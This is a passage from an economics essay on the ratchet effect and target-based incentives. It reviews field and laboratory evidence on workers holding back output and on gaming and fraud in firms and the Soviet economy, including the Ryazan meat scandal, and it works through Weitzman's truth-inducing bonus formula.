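Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, argued that the conventional view was too pessimistic. They showed that managers who receive a fixed bonus for reaching the target, as well as a reward for exceeding it, produce below their potential only under certain conditions.

A fixed bonus could change the manager's calculation. The manager who stopped at 104 units was comparing $2 with the effort of selling one more. If the target is 110 and reaching it is worth $500, the manager will gladly put in another $22.50 worth of effort to sell six more. Hitting 110 exactly leaves next year's target at 110, so the manager isn't penalized for reaching it. But head office can get 120 units this way only if it already knows enough to set a target of 120.

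Bain and colleagues also showed that a planner can use ratcheting to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity is growing. Weitzman's rule suggests how growth might show up even when managers hold back. Suppose the region could sell four more units each year, and the manager always stops 16 units short of capacity. Sales then grow by four a year, and the target settles 10 units behind them, where it also rises by four a year (0.4 × 10 = 4). A planner who sees the manager beat the target by 10 every year can work out that capacity is growing by four a year, but not that the region could sell another 16 units.

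The best possible policy can still produce a ratchet effect. Freixas and colleagues cite work by Holmström showing that a planner who can commit to a rule does better by revising targets than by fixing them, despite the ratchet effect. Better targets may justify some lost effort.

### Evidence that workers hold back

The earliest evidence comes from the shop floor. A worker quoted by Mathewson in 1931 had learned "never to work at anything like full capacity", because superiors came to expect whatever they found they could get. In 1952, Donald Roy described machine shop workers restricting output in a similar way. Laffont and Tirole repeat a story about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock so as not to look too productive. These accounts are good evidence of why people hold back, but they don't show how much output a company loses.

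In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) used company records to study retail store managers whose targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who had sold well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who cut back were more likely to beat the next year's target than those who didn't.

This is what the ratchet effect would look like, but a manager may also relax because this year's bonus is already safe. Artz, Böke and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets*, followed 511 employees in 43 stores of a European clothing retailer. The employees earned a fixed monthly bonus for reaching a sales target. Head office set all twelve monthly targets once a year and did not revise them, so strong sales in March could not raise the target for April. Employees still sold more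 late in the month when the bonus was in doubt than when it was safe or out of reach. After 90% of the month, only 23% of targets were still in doubt.

The second result in the store study doesn't settle the question either. Someone who slows down for any reason will get a lower target if the target depends on sales. To separate the explanations, researchers need a case where the amount of ratcheting changes while the bonus stays the same.

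In August 2016, CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, changed how it set monthly sales goals. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied about 320 of its salespeople, who earned roughly half their pay by meeting these goals. Before the change, about 55 supervisors set the goals as they liked. Some barely reacted to good sales, while others raised the next goal by as much as the salesperson had beaten the last one. On average, beating a goal by 10% raised the next by about 6%. The company then moved everyone to the same published formula, with the same payments for reaching a goal.

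The people with the strictest supervisors improved the most, as we would expect if ratcheting had been holding sales down. Sales rose by about an extra 19% for each standard deviation of ratcheting by the old supervisor. Moving from no ratcheting to some reduced sales by about twice as much as moving from average to high. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing all of the supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because no firm could credibly promise never to look at past sales.

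The reorganisation also changed other things, though the researchers checked for several of them. A comparison between supervisors before the change pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Some support comes from an earlier experiment at CCU, which raised salespeople's goals for one product category and lowered them for another. Salespeople whose supervisors didn't ratchet sold more in the category with the lower goal, while those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily did the opposite.

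The new formula did not remove ratcheting. It set each goal at 25% of the previous month's sales, plus 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales twelve months earlier. These shares add up to 100%, so each extra sale still raised goals over the next year by a full unit in total. In Weitzman's model, salespeople who discounted future pay at ordinary interest rates would have had almost no incentive to sell more under either system. Yet they responded strongly to the change, perhaps because they looked only a month or so ahead. An extra sale raised the next month's goal by about 0.6 units under an average supervisor, but by only 0.25 units under the formula. Weitzman's model may therefore predict the direction of the effect correctly but not its size when people don't plan a year ahead.

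Daily sales under the formula also slowed as salespeople approached their goals:

| Share of monthly goal already sold | Daily sales, compared with below 80% |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | −8.3% |
| 90–100% | −11.8% |
| 100–110% | −18.1% |
| 110–120% | −23.4% |
| Over 120% | −27.0% |

Salespeople kept earning more commission until sales reached 125% of the goal, so having a safe bonus doesn't easily explain why they slowed down at 85%. Sales could also have slowed because customers who stocked up early needed less later in the month. But the salespeople's union told the company that its goals acted as a "brake on sales".

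Experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Bojilov and colleagues describe work by Bellemare and Shearer with tree planters paid by the tree. Planters reduced effort by about 20% when they heard that high earnings would lower their rate, or that low productivity would raise it. In the laboratory, *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) found that people worked below their ability when the experimenters measured each person's output separately, but groups judged on their total held back only if members could talk to each other. Charness and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the market was competitive. CCU faced little competition for its workers, which may help explain why the effect there was so large.

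Ratcheting can encourage managers to hold back results, but it can also discourage another kind of gaming. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, found that budgets adjusted unevenly to earnings surprises, because increases in earnings tended to last. According to Hwang's summary, this discouraged managers from using accounting estimates to raise reported profit. A manager who borrows profit from next year has less to report that year and, with ratcheting, a higher target to meet.

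Brück, Knauer and colleagues surveyed bank employees for *Determinants of the ratchet effect* and found that more risk-averse people were more inclined to hold back results. Ambitious employees and those with a say in their targets were less inclined to. As Weitzman's model would predict, people who expected to leave soon sometimes held back less, but this depended on their age. The survey relied on what employees were willing to report, and few would be keen to admit to their employer that they hold back.

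### Why senior managers may not hold back

The strongest evidence against the ratchet effect concerns more senior staff. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier researchers, they found that targets rose after good results. But managers who had done well thought their next targets were easier, so the researchers rejected the ratchet effect for this group.

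Their test distinguishes a higher target from a harder one. Suppose a manager expects to sell 110 units, give or take 20, and has a target of 100. The chance of reaching it is about 69%. The manager then sells 120, and head office raises the target to 108. If the manager still expects to sell 110 next year, the chance falls to 54%. But if the good year came from a new customer who will keep buying, and the manager now expects to sell 125, the chance rises to 80%. Company records would contain the same increase from 100 to 108 in both cases. Matějka and colleagues argue that earlier tests could therefore find a ratchet effect where none existed, and that researchers should ask whether good performance makes the next target feel harder.

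This is an improvement, but it may miss some holding back. If the manager with the new customer had deliberately stopped at 110, the next target would have been 104 instead of 108, and the chance of reaching it about 85% instead of 80%. Even though the target became easier after a good year, the manager would still have gained by selling less. Whether this happens in practice depends on how head office treats managers who have proved their worth. Managers who have just succeeded may also feel more confident, which would make any target seem easier.

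LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting* gives a reason why good managers might not hold back results. In it, Wim Van der Stede describes a survey of 666 businesses and business units he carried out with Matějka and two others. When managers of highly profitable units missed a target, their companies commonly lowered the next one. Managers of less profitable units got higher targets when they succeeded but rarely got lower ones when they failed. Good managers therefore had relatively easy targets year after year, and a manager who hid good results might lose them.

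Matějka and colleagues found that perceived target difficulty fell more where long-term promises were more credible, and where successful managers had more information that their superiors lacked. Companies seem to let such managers keep some of the benefit of what they know, instead of raising the next target enough to remove it all. This resembles the commitment that Freixas and colleagues thought planners lacked, although no one wrote it into a contract.

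The different results may therefore reflect how each organisation uses past performance. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* describes another study that Matějka worked on, covering 354 units of a European government agency that helped the long-term unemployed find work. When the agency set a unit's next target mainly from its own results, managers who had met their targets early tended to slow down in the fourth quarter. When it gave more weight to the results of similar units, they did not slow down. So managers do hold back in some settings, and seniority alone is unlikely to explain why others don't.

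Van der Stede suspects that easier targets for good managers eventually run out, but the survey did not cover a long enough period to test this. A manager who expects the company to become less generous next year has a reason to start holding back results now.

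## Bending results to fit the number in companies and Soviet factories

Managers hold back sales with next year's target in mind, but they bend results to meet the current target. A sales manager who needs to sell 100 units in a quarter to earn a bonus, and has sold 97 by the last week, can bend the result in several ways.

Working hard to keep a promise isn't bending, and getting people to work harder is one reason companies set targets at all. A useful test is whether the company is better off once both this quarter and the next are over. Suppose each unit costs $50 to make and sells for $100:

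| How the manager gets from 97 to 100 | Change in sales over both quarters | Change in profit, before the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three new customers | +3 | +$150 |
| Gives three January customers $10 off to order in December | 0 | −$30 |
| Ships three of January's units unfinished | 0 | −$75 |
| Records three orders that nobody placed | 0 | −$90 |

Finishing a unit at the customer's site costs an extra $25 here. The invented orders lead the plant to make three units too many, and it sells each of them at a $30 loss.

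The table runs only roughly from helpful to harmful, since a discount on thousands of units can cost more than a single invented order. False reports tend to do the most damage because they also mislead everyone who plans around the figures.

Real cases are harder to sort. A December discount might attract some customers who would never have bought otherwise and some who would have bought in January anyway. A manager who works late in December may take it easy in January, so even extra effort can be partly offset in the next quarter.

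### From early shipments to invented sales

Jensen describes managers at a heavy equipment maker who needed to record a sale before the quarter closed, but whose machines were unfinished. They shipped the machines from their plant in England to the Netherlands anyway and finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer. This let the managers record the sale in time and collect their bonuses, but the added expense lowered the company's overall profit.

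Jensen also watched the senior managers of another manufacturer struggle to reach their annual bonus targets. In September they announced that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the year ended. By November they were clearly going to miss the targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

The same bonus plan can give managers a reason to raise this year's profit or to lower it. Suppose they need a profit of $10 million to earn the bonus. If they can reach $9.5 million, pulling $500,000 of profit forward from next year earns it. If they can reach only $7 million, they will miss the bonus anyway, so recording $2 million of next year's costs now loses them nothing and makes next year's target easier to reach. However, Jensen infers the motive from the timing, and a company having a terrible year might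 report a record loss for honest reasons.

Some managers go further and commit fraud. The American securities regulator charged that staff at the software company Informix backdated contracts to move revenue into earlier quarters and secretly promised customers refunds. It said Informix overstated its earnings by $295 million between 1994 and 1997. At the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech technology company, investigators found that about 70% of nearly $160 million in reported sales was fictitious. One executive there had earned $25 million in bonuses for meeting sales targets.

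Jensen picked these cases because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often such things happen. A 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gives some idea. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, reports its results for 2,614 firms:

| Share of senior executives' pay that depended on performance | Firms reporting accounting fraud in the past year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
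| Up to half | 10.5% |
| More than half | 15.5% |

Performance pay may not have caused the whole difference. Firms that rely heavily on it could differ in size or industry, or be better at catching fraud.

### Whether year-end sales come from effort or timing

Shifts in the timing of sales are harder to count than fraud because each sale is real. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year and lower at the beginning, beyond the usual seasonal pattern of the calendar year. Oyer points out that bonus plans give salespeople and executives reasons to change prices, influence when customers buy, and work harder at some times than at others.

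A rise in sales followed by a fall fits all three. If sales are 20 units above normal in December and 20 below in January, salespeople may have moved 20 orders from January to December. Or they may have found 20 extra customers in December and then lost 20 in January by working less hard.

Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, summarise the dispute that followed. They read Oyer as concluding that the harm from moving orders outweighed any benefit from targets. In 2008, Steenburgh found the opposite in individual salespeople's records, where the gain from extra effort exceeded the loss from shifted timing. Steenburgh also showed that adding the salespeople's figures together could have produced a conclusion like Oyer's.

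Company totals can mislead because movements in opposite directions cancel out. If one salesperson pulls ten orders into December to reach a target, and another who has no hope of a bonus pushes ten into January, the total doesn't change.

Second, totals can make gaming look worse than it is if the company also pays bonuses during the year. Suppose a sales force sells 100 units in an ordinary month, 120 in March, June and September, when quarterly bonuses are due, 140 in December, and 90 the following January. Compared with an ordinary month, December is up 40 and January is down 10, so at most a quarter of December's gain came from January. A researcher who doesn't know about the quarterly bonuses might compare both months with the February to November average, which is 106. December would then seem up only 34 and January down 16, and almost half of December's gain would seem to have come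 from January.

Chung and colleagues followed 348 salespeople at a company selling office equipment. They earned a 1.5% commission on sales, $1,500 for each of the first three quarterly targets they met, $4,000 for meeting the annual target, and an extra 3% on sales above the annual target. Someone who was $10,000 short of the annual target in late December had a strong reason to bring a $10,000 order forward from January. The order earned a $150 commission in either month, but booking it in December also earned the $4,000 bonus.

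Even so, the researchers found no sign that sales moved between quarters. They concluded that bonuses made every type of salesperson more productive. The quarterly bonuses mainly helped weaker performers, by keeping them within reach of the annual target.

This is good evidence that bonuses don't always lead people to move orders. But Steenburgh's study seems to cover the same company, so the two results are not independent, and Oyer's data came from many industries. A salesperson can only move an order if the customer agrees, and an office with a fixed budget for copiers may be unable to change when it buys. The company also took care not to raise salespeople's targets because of their own good results. Chung and colleagues contrast the company with a firm studied by Misra and Nair, where targets reduced sales. That firm did raise targets in this way and paid no commission above a ceiling.

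### Delivering a published profit forecast

A company that publishes a forecast of its own profit is much like a manager with a matching reward. It can close a small gap through accounting, without selling anything more. Suppose it has forecast $100 million and is heading for $97 million. It can lower its estimate of unpaid customer bills by $3 million, which raises this year's profit by the same amount. If the customers then don't pay, the loss appears next year. This pattern fits Kasznik's finding that firms which fell short of their forecasts made choices that raised income.

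Managers who are ahead can do the reverse. Jensen cites a case at Ralphs, which belonged to the American grocer Kroger. When quarterly profit beat the budget, some executives put the extra money into various accounts instead of reporting it as income. This was an internal budget, not a public forecast, but it shows why results that match a forecast deserve some suspicion, since a manager can save profit from a good quarter to meet the target in a weaker one later.

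*The Fourth Quarter Earnings Effect* finds that companies' earnings average 47% lower in the last quarter than in the other three, so year-end profits don't generally show companies inflating their results. Companies determined to reach an annual forecast may still be raising their profits then, but if so, larger costs elsewhere outweigh the effect in the average.

### How Soviet managers met the plan

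In the Soviet Union, most managers' rewards and reputations depended on the ratio of output to plan. The Politburo set priorities, and planners turned them into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Harrison cites Joseph Berliner's 1957 study, based on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet economy, for the size of the rewards. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. A director on 1,000 rubles a month with a 30% bonus would therefore earn 1,000 rubles at 99% of the plan and 1,300 at 100%.

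Managers tried to make the plan easier before the year began. Planners based targets on the output already achieved, so a manager with good past results could hardly claim low capacity, but could still ask for more resources. Linz explains in *Ratchet Effect* that managers ordered more materials than they needed and kept asking for investment. This cost them little because enterprises did not have to cover their costs from sales. New equipment would eventually lead to a higher target, but only after a state committee certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way.

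Managers then hid some of the materials, machines or workers they received, in case a supplier failed or the planners suddenly raised the quota. Some also produced more than the plan required and kept the unreported surplus for a bad month or sold it unofficially. They had to keep these reserves secret because planners would have put them to use.

Hidden reserves could also make a factory or farm look more efficient than it was. Harrison describes a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that grew part of its crop on land it had not declared. If a farm harvests 2,200 tons from 1,100 hectares but reports only 1,000 hectares, its yield appears to be 2.2 tons per hectare instead of 2.

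Without enough reserves, managers rushed to finish at the end of the period. In Cheliabinsk, builders completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. In the last days of 1960, city leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked such things as floors, plaster, water and heating, and in some cases roofs. Repairs to the housing added in 1958 and 1959 cost 27 million rubles. The city administration had also secretly reduced its own construction plan for 1959, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a bonus of a million rubles.

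How planners measured output affected what managers delivered. Planners set most industrial targets in rubles at fixed prices, and food quotas by weight or volume. A furniture factory can reach a quota in rubles with fewer pieces if it makes expensive wardrobes instead of cheap stools. One factory in Harrison's records instead valued its furniture at provisional prices that were higher than the final ones. A quota in tons does not measure whether food is edible. In Kalinin province, officials counted nearly 20 tons of inedible meat, and planned to sell much of it back to the farms that had supplied it.

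### Output that existed only on paper

The Russian word *pripiski* means "add-ons", the output that managers reported but had not produced. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that has to deliver 100 tons, delivers 70 and reports 100. Its customer knows it is 30 tons short, so the steelworks needs the customer's silence. Fraud in a planned economy therefore required cooperation. The customer might keep quiet to stay on good terms with its only supplier, and the steelworks director's superiors might keep quiet because they shared the credit.

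The mildest version was to borrow from the following month. A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its plan for August 1943 on the last day of the month, but it didn't do so until 15 September. It therefore started September's work two weeks late, and 44% of that month's plan was still undone at the end of September. The factory reported on 2 October that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the plan, but it didn't finish the work until 15 October. A factory can stay two weeks behind indefinitely, provided its customer goes along with it and nothing else goes wrong. This one probably got into trouble because the ministry awarded it third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew it hadn't earned the prize, began to grumble.

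In other schemes, neither side expected the goods to arrive. In November 1960, farms in Ovruch, Ukraine, had not delivered enough potatoes to meet their plan, so local leaders let them sell 2,000 tons that they would supposedly store until spring. The state purchasing office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms had to buy them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. In the records, the farms had met their plan and the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. But the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and people in the industrial east of the republic went short of food.

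Real goods could also be counted twice. In 1958, when one district was about to miss its quota of 38.4 tons of dairy products, officials sent farm agents to buy butter and other products in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. They brought back about a ton and a half, which the farms resold to the state at a loss.

For *Forging Success*, Harrison sorted 88 proven cases that Communist Party investigators examined between 1943 and 1962, before the reforms of 1965 and 1971:

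| Method | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Using hidden reserves | 5 | 3% |
| Reporting unfinished work as finished | 21 | 7% |
| Simple fraud, such as substandard goods | 15 | 17% |
| Joint schemes by sellers and buyers | 23 | 18% |
| Unclear | 31 | 8% |

Joint schemes involved more than 12 people on average, while the other methods involved no more than about five. These averages are only rough indications, because each is based on between one and twelve cases. Some cases involved more than one method.

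### How much managers cheated and what happened to them

People who had worked in the Soviet system told researchers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. Berliner's informants said managers often "prolonged" the month by counting some of the next month's output toward it, but seldom risked inventing a figure.

The archives contain much bigger frauds. Among the party investigations for which Harrison could calculate a figure, the average fraud covered up 22% of the plan and cost the state almost 1.7 million rubles. A few enormous cases raised the average loss, but the median was 329,000 rubles. In a separate set of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, the average fraud was 25% of the plan, but the median loss was only 20,000 rubles. The average monthly wage was about 570 rubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961.

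These figures are consistent with the interviews. Small frauds probably escaped notice or seemed too trivial to report to Moscow, so the archives contain mostly large ones. In a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, 88 proven cases in twenty years can only be a small fraction of the frauds committed.

Like managers who stop at the forecast, the managers whom investigators caught filing false reports usually claimed little more than their target. In 16 cases where Harrison found the reported figure, none was below 100% of the plan, and the median was 100.9%. A bigger lie would have invited a higher target the next year.

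Alec Nove argued in 1956 that cheating need not distort estimates of Soviet growth, because managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in the next. If true output grows from 100 to 110 and managers overstate it by 5% in both years, they report 105 and then 115.5, and growth is still 10%. But if they overstate the second year by 10%, they report 121, and growth appears to be about 15%. Stephen Shenfield thought cheating would increase when plans became harder to meet, and Harrison's evidence supports him. Cases came in three waves, the largest of which peaked in 1960, and individual frauds were bigger in years when there were more of them. If stricter policing had caused the waves, investigators would have caught smaller frauds too.

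The state occasionally punished plan fraud harshly. After a secret decree in July 1946, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October and January. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. Harrison found that each additional conspirator added about five months to the average sentence in a case, and more than a year to the longest. But the campaign soon faded, and by June 1947 Russia's justice minister was asking to stop filing monthly reports because there was so little to report.

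At other times, the party was lenient. Four out of five investigations ended with a transfer to another job or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. The penalties were unrelated to the size of the fraud. Harrison suggests that the party was lenient because the state could not easily replace experienced managers and their superiors were often involved. Leaders may also have preferred a false report to admitting that the plan was impossible. A manager who was short of the plan in December was therefore certain to lose a bonus unless he lied, and lying would probably bring a reprimand at worst.

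Harrison also noticed that surprisingly few trials had three to five defendants. He infers that groups of this size were the best at avoiding detection, since they were big enough to include a buyer and a superior but small enough to stay loyal. This is rather speculative, because it assumes that such groups were common, and the gap is much less obvious in the party's own investigations.

### The Ryazan meat pledge

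The most notorious case began with a public promise in Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow with about 1.5 million people. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs the case from party archives. The region's party chief, Aleksei Larionov, was an ally of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production.

The region had delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December 1958, a regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev to tell him. Within days, an official from Moscow asked for three times the plan, or 150,000 tons, supposedly at Khrushchev's request. Larionov announced the new pledge on 3 January, and the national newspaper *Pravda* soon put it on the front page. In February, Khrushchev visited Ryazan and praised it.

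Larionov can hardly have believed this number, since his own party had just chosen a figure half as large. Local officials had been falsifying Ryazan's milk figures for years, and the region had reported that production tripled between 1953 and 1958. That reported success may have made the new number look less absurd in Moscow, and Khrushchev now asked the region for a similar increase in meat.

By 1 October the region was still 25,000 tons short of its second "plan" of 102,000 tons. Another 26,300 tons then appeared in ten days. The deputy head of Russia's statistical office was suspicious and sent two officials to investigate, but Larionov demanded that he recall them, and he did.

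The region did not have enough cattle for the remaining 48,000 tons. Larionov set up a "meat commission" that took animals from farms and households. Its members rang district leaders in the middle of the night, and sometimes demanded 600 tons by nine the next morning. Farms handed over young and underweight cattle that they needed to rebuild their herds. On 16 December 1959, Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later worked out where they had come from:

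| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat the region really produced | About 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted in advance and left on farms | 31,200 |
| Meat that existed only on receipts | 16,800 |

These sources add up to slightly less than 150,000 tons, perhaps because, as Gorlizki suspects, the figure for false receipts is too low.

Buying meat elsewhere was legal. Agents searched neighbouring regions and even Moscow shops, and spent 237 million rubles, or 6,000 rubles a ton, on meat that added nothing to the country's food supply. A rule from August 1959 also let farms weigh thin animals, count them towards that year's plan and fatten them for later delivery, but officials in Ryazan counted some of these animals twice and invented others. To create the false receipts, shops and cooperatives sold meat back to farms on paper, and the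 farms delivered it to the state again as new.

Real production had still risen by about a quarter in one year, which would have been impressive against the original plan of 51,000 tons. But Larionov promised 200,000 tons for 1960, when the region had fewer cattle and already owed the state many of the animals it had counted in advance.

The farms were ruined. By October 1960, according to figures Harrison takes from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Many farms could not pay their workers, and some workers stopped coming.

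News of the fraud reached Moscow slowly. In April 1960, a procurement official named Aleksei Evtiukhin wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. His district's party chief organised a meeting to denounce him as a drunkard, and collected more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries calling him a liar. Evtiukhin backed down. But by late summer the leaks were too hard to suppress. Larionov killed himself on 22 September, just before Moscow was due to dismiss him. The party expelled five leading officials in the region, and nobody there faced prosecution.

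Harrison argues that the lies were better for consumers in the long run than an honest attempt to deliver 150,000 tons, which would have meant slaughtering even more of the herd. This seems right where forged receipts spared cattle from slaughter. It is an exception, since a false report usually does more harm than the real work would have. But the lies also led Khrushchev to hold Ryazan up as a model, and other regions responded with huge pledges. One region could cover a shortfall by buying meat from its neighbours, but this could not work once they were all trying to do it.

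### Why one region lied more than another

Pressure from above can't fully explain the fraud, because other regions came under similar pressure and cheated less. Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region whose party chief, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was obsessed with overtaking it:

| Meat reported for 1959, in tons | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 150,000 | About 97,000 |
| Bought | 39,500 | About 37,000 |
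| Counted in advance | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Existed only on receipts | 16,800 | Under 1,000 |

Both regions bought plenty of meat, which was legal, but only Ryazan relied heavily on the riskier methods. Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. False receipts required farms, shops, buyers and accountants to give matching accounts, and someone in each district had to coordinate them. Few officials would commit a crime for a boss who was likely to blame them for it. Larionov protected his district chiefs, and 15 of the 18 he relied on in 1956 were still in their posts in 1960. The five districts with the most false receipts were all run by his close allies. Pcheliakov bullied and dismissed his district chiefs, replacing 40 of them in 1954 and 1955 alone, in a region with 42 districts.

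The comparison is imperfect because Kirov had not promised Khrushchev three plans in 1959. Its most extreme pledge, of 180,000 tons, came in April 1960, and the campaign began to collapse that summer, before the end-of-year rush that had produced so much of the fraud in Ryazan. But people in the two regions also reacted differently to cheating. Dozens of local dignitaries in Ryazan signed a letter to protect the fraud, while Pcheliakov's opponents in Kirov began investigating false reports before Moscow knew about them.

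## Pay formulas that reward an honest forecast

Soviet enterprise directors had good reason to argue for lower targets, since a lower target made the bonus easier to earn. In 1971, the Soviet government began introducing a formula meant to reverse this incentive by paying an enterprise more if it set itself a higher target. Economists call this a truth-inducing pay scheme, meaning that agents earn most by forecasting what they expect to deliver. Weitzman worked out its mathematics in 1976.

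### The Soviet formula

The scheme has three stages. Planners first give the enterprise a tentative target, based on what they know, and a tentative bonus for meeting it. The enterprise then chooses its own target, higher or lower, and this changes the planned bonus:

planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (own target − tentative target)

At the end of the year, planners compare output with the enterprise's own target. If output is higher, they add a reward:

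bonus = planned bonus + α × (output − own target)

If output is lower, they subtract a penalty:

bonus = planned bonus − γ × (own target − output)

β is the reward for promising one more unit, α is the reward for each unit beyond the promise, and γ is the penalty for each unit short of it. The formula needs 0 < α < β < γ. Soviet rules set α at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

Suppose a director knows that a factory can make 120 units. The tentative target is 100 units, and the tentative bonus is 50,000 rubles. The planned bonus rises by 1,000 rubles for each unit the director announces above the tentative target. The factory then earns 700 rubles for each unit it makes beyond the announced number, or loses 1,300 for each unit it falls short. Announcing 120 earns the factory 70,000 rubles. Announcing 100 earns it 50,000 plus 14,000 for the 20 extra units, or 64,000 in total.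 Announcing 140 raises the planned bonus to 90,000, but the factory loses 26,000 for falling 20 units short, which also leaves 64,000.

The same calculation for other levels of output gives these bonuses:

| Own target | Makes 100 | Makes 120 | Makes 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **50** | 64 | 78 |
| 120 | 44 | **70** | 84 |
| 140 | 38 | 64 | **90** |

Whatever the factory can make, the director earns most by announcing exactly that. And whatever the director has announced, making more always pays more.

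Rearranging the formula shows why. With these coefficients, it is the same as

bonus = 50 + (output − 100) − 0.3 × (gap between output and own target)

The factory earns 1 for every unit it makes and loses 0.3 for every unit by which it misses its own forecast. The scheme combines pay for results with a small reward for matching the forecast. If the director promises and delivers 100 units instead of 120, the factory earns 20 less, whereas a pure matching reward would be the same in both cases.

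### When the director is unsure

Few directors know exactly what their factories will produce. Suppose output follows the same bell curve as the sales manager's sales, centred on 120, and let p be the chance that output reaches the director's target. Promising one more unit adds β for certain. If output reaches the target, one fewer unit counts as extra, which costs α. If output falls short, the shortfall is one unit bigger, which costs γ. On average, the director gains

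β − αp − γ(1 − p)

At a target of 110, p is about 70%, and promising one more unit gains 1 − 0.49 − 0.39, or 0.12. At 130, p is about 30%, and one more unit loses 0.12. The best target is where the gain is zero, and solving for p gives Weitzman's result:

p = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

With coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, this is 0.3/0.6, or one half. The director announces 120, the midpoint, and meets the target in half of all years. Planners can get a more cautious or more ambitious target by changing the coefficients:

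| α | β | γ | Chance of meeting the target | Target announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 50% | 120 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.0 | 77% | 105 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 33% | 129 |

This formula rewards directors for announcing a percentile of their likely output, which can differ from the average. Suppose a factory makes 120 units in four years out of five, but only 70 when its main furnace breaks down. Its average output is 110, but the director does best by announcing 120. If planners add up the targets of ten such factories, they will expect 1,200 units and get 1,100 on average, even though every director reported honestly.

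Weitzman argued that planners should base the coefficients on what promises are worth to the people who rely on them. The sales manager's perishable product costs $50 to make, or $80 in a rush, and $20 to destroy if nobody buys it. At a price of $100, a sale that the manager promised in advance is worth $50 to the firm, and an unexpected one is worth $20. A promised sale that never happens costs $120, because the firm loses $100 in revenue and pays $20 for disposal. If the coefficients are proportional to these amounts, the manager will announce the number that has a (120 − 50)/(120 − 20), or 70%, chance of being met. That number is about 110, which is also the best number for the plant to make.

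Weitzman thought γ should probably be relatively high for basic materials, because a shortage of them can stop one factory after another. But there was no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

Risk-averse directors announce lower targets. At a target of 120, promising one more unit raises the bonus by 0.3 in a good year and lowers it by 0.3 in a bad one. A director who cares only about the average bonus is indifferent. But bonuses are small in bad years, so most people would miss the money more then. If losing one ruble in a bad year matters as much to the director as gaining 1.5 rubles in a good year, the director will lower the target to about 115, which has a 60% chance of being met. Planners who don't know how much directors dislike risk can conclude only that the chance of meeting the announced target is at least one half.

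### When the director can change the result

So far, only luck has affected output once the director has set the target. Weitzman also considered a director who can make up a shortfall by working harder. If the effort needed for one more unit is as unpleasant as losing 1.1 from the bonus, the director will prefer the extra work to the penalty of 1.3 per unit of shortfall, so output will never fall below the target.

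The cost of effort then replaces γ in the formula. The chance of reaching the target without extra effort becomes (1.1 − 1)/(1.1 − 0.7), or one quarter, and the director announces about 133. In three years out of four, the factory would fall short without extra effort, so the director works harder and hits the target exactly. Planners get more output and can rely on the announced target.

However, the same algebra applies if the director closes the gap by shipping unfinished goods or inventing output. The director gains whenever doing so costs less than the penalty. The formula does reduce the temptation to cheat over the last few units. A narrow miss could cost a director the whole bonus under the older system, but under this one a factory that promises 120 and makes 119 loses 1.3 out of 70.

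Directors also gain by moving output between years. Suppose the factory has promised 120 units and is heading for 128. The eight extra units earn 0.7 each this year, but they earn 1 each if the director holds them over and includes them in next year's promise. If the factory is heading for 113 instead, borrowing seven units from next year saves 1.3 each now and costs 1 each later. Either way, the director gains 0.3 per unit by making the result match the forecast.

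The formula also covers only what planners measure. Weitzman assumed the factory's inputs and mix of products were fixed, so the model leaves out directors who meet an honest forecast in rubles by switching to more expensive goods.

### When the answer affects next year's target

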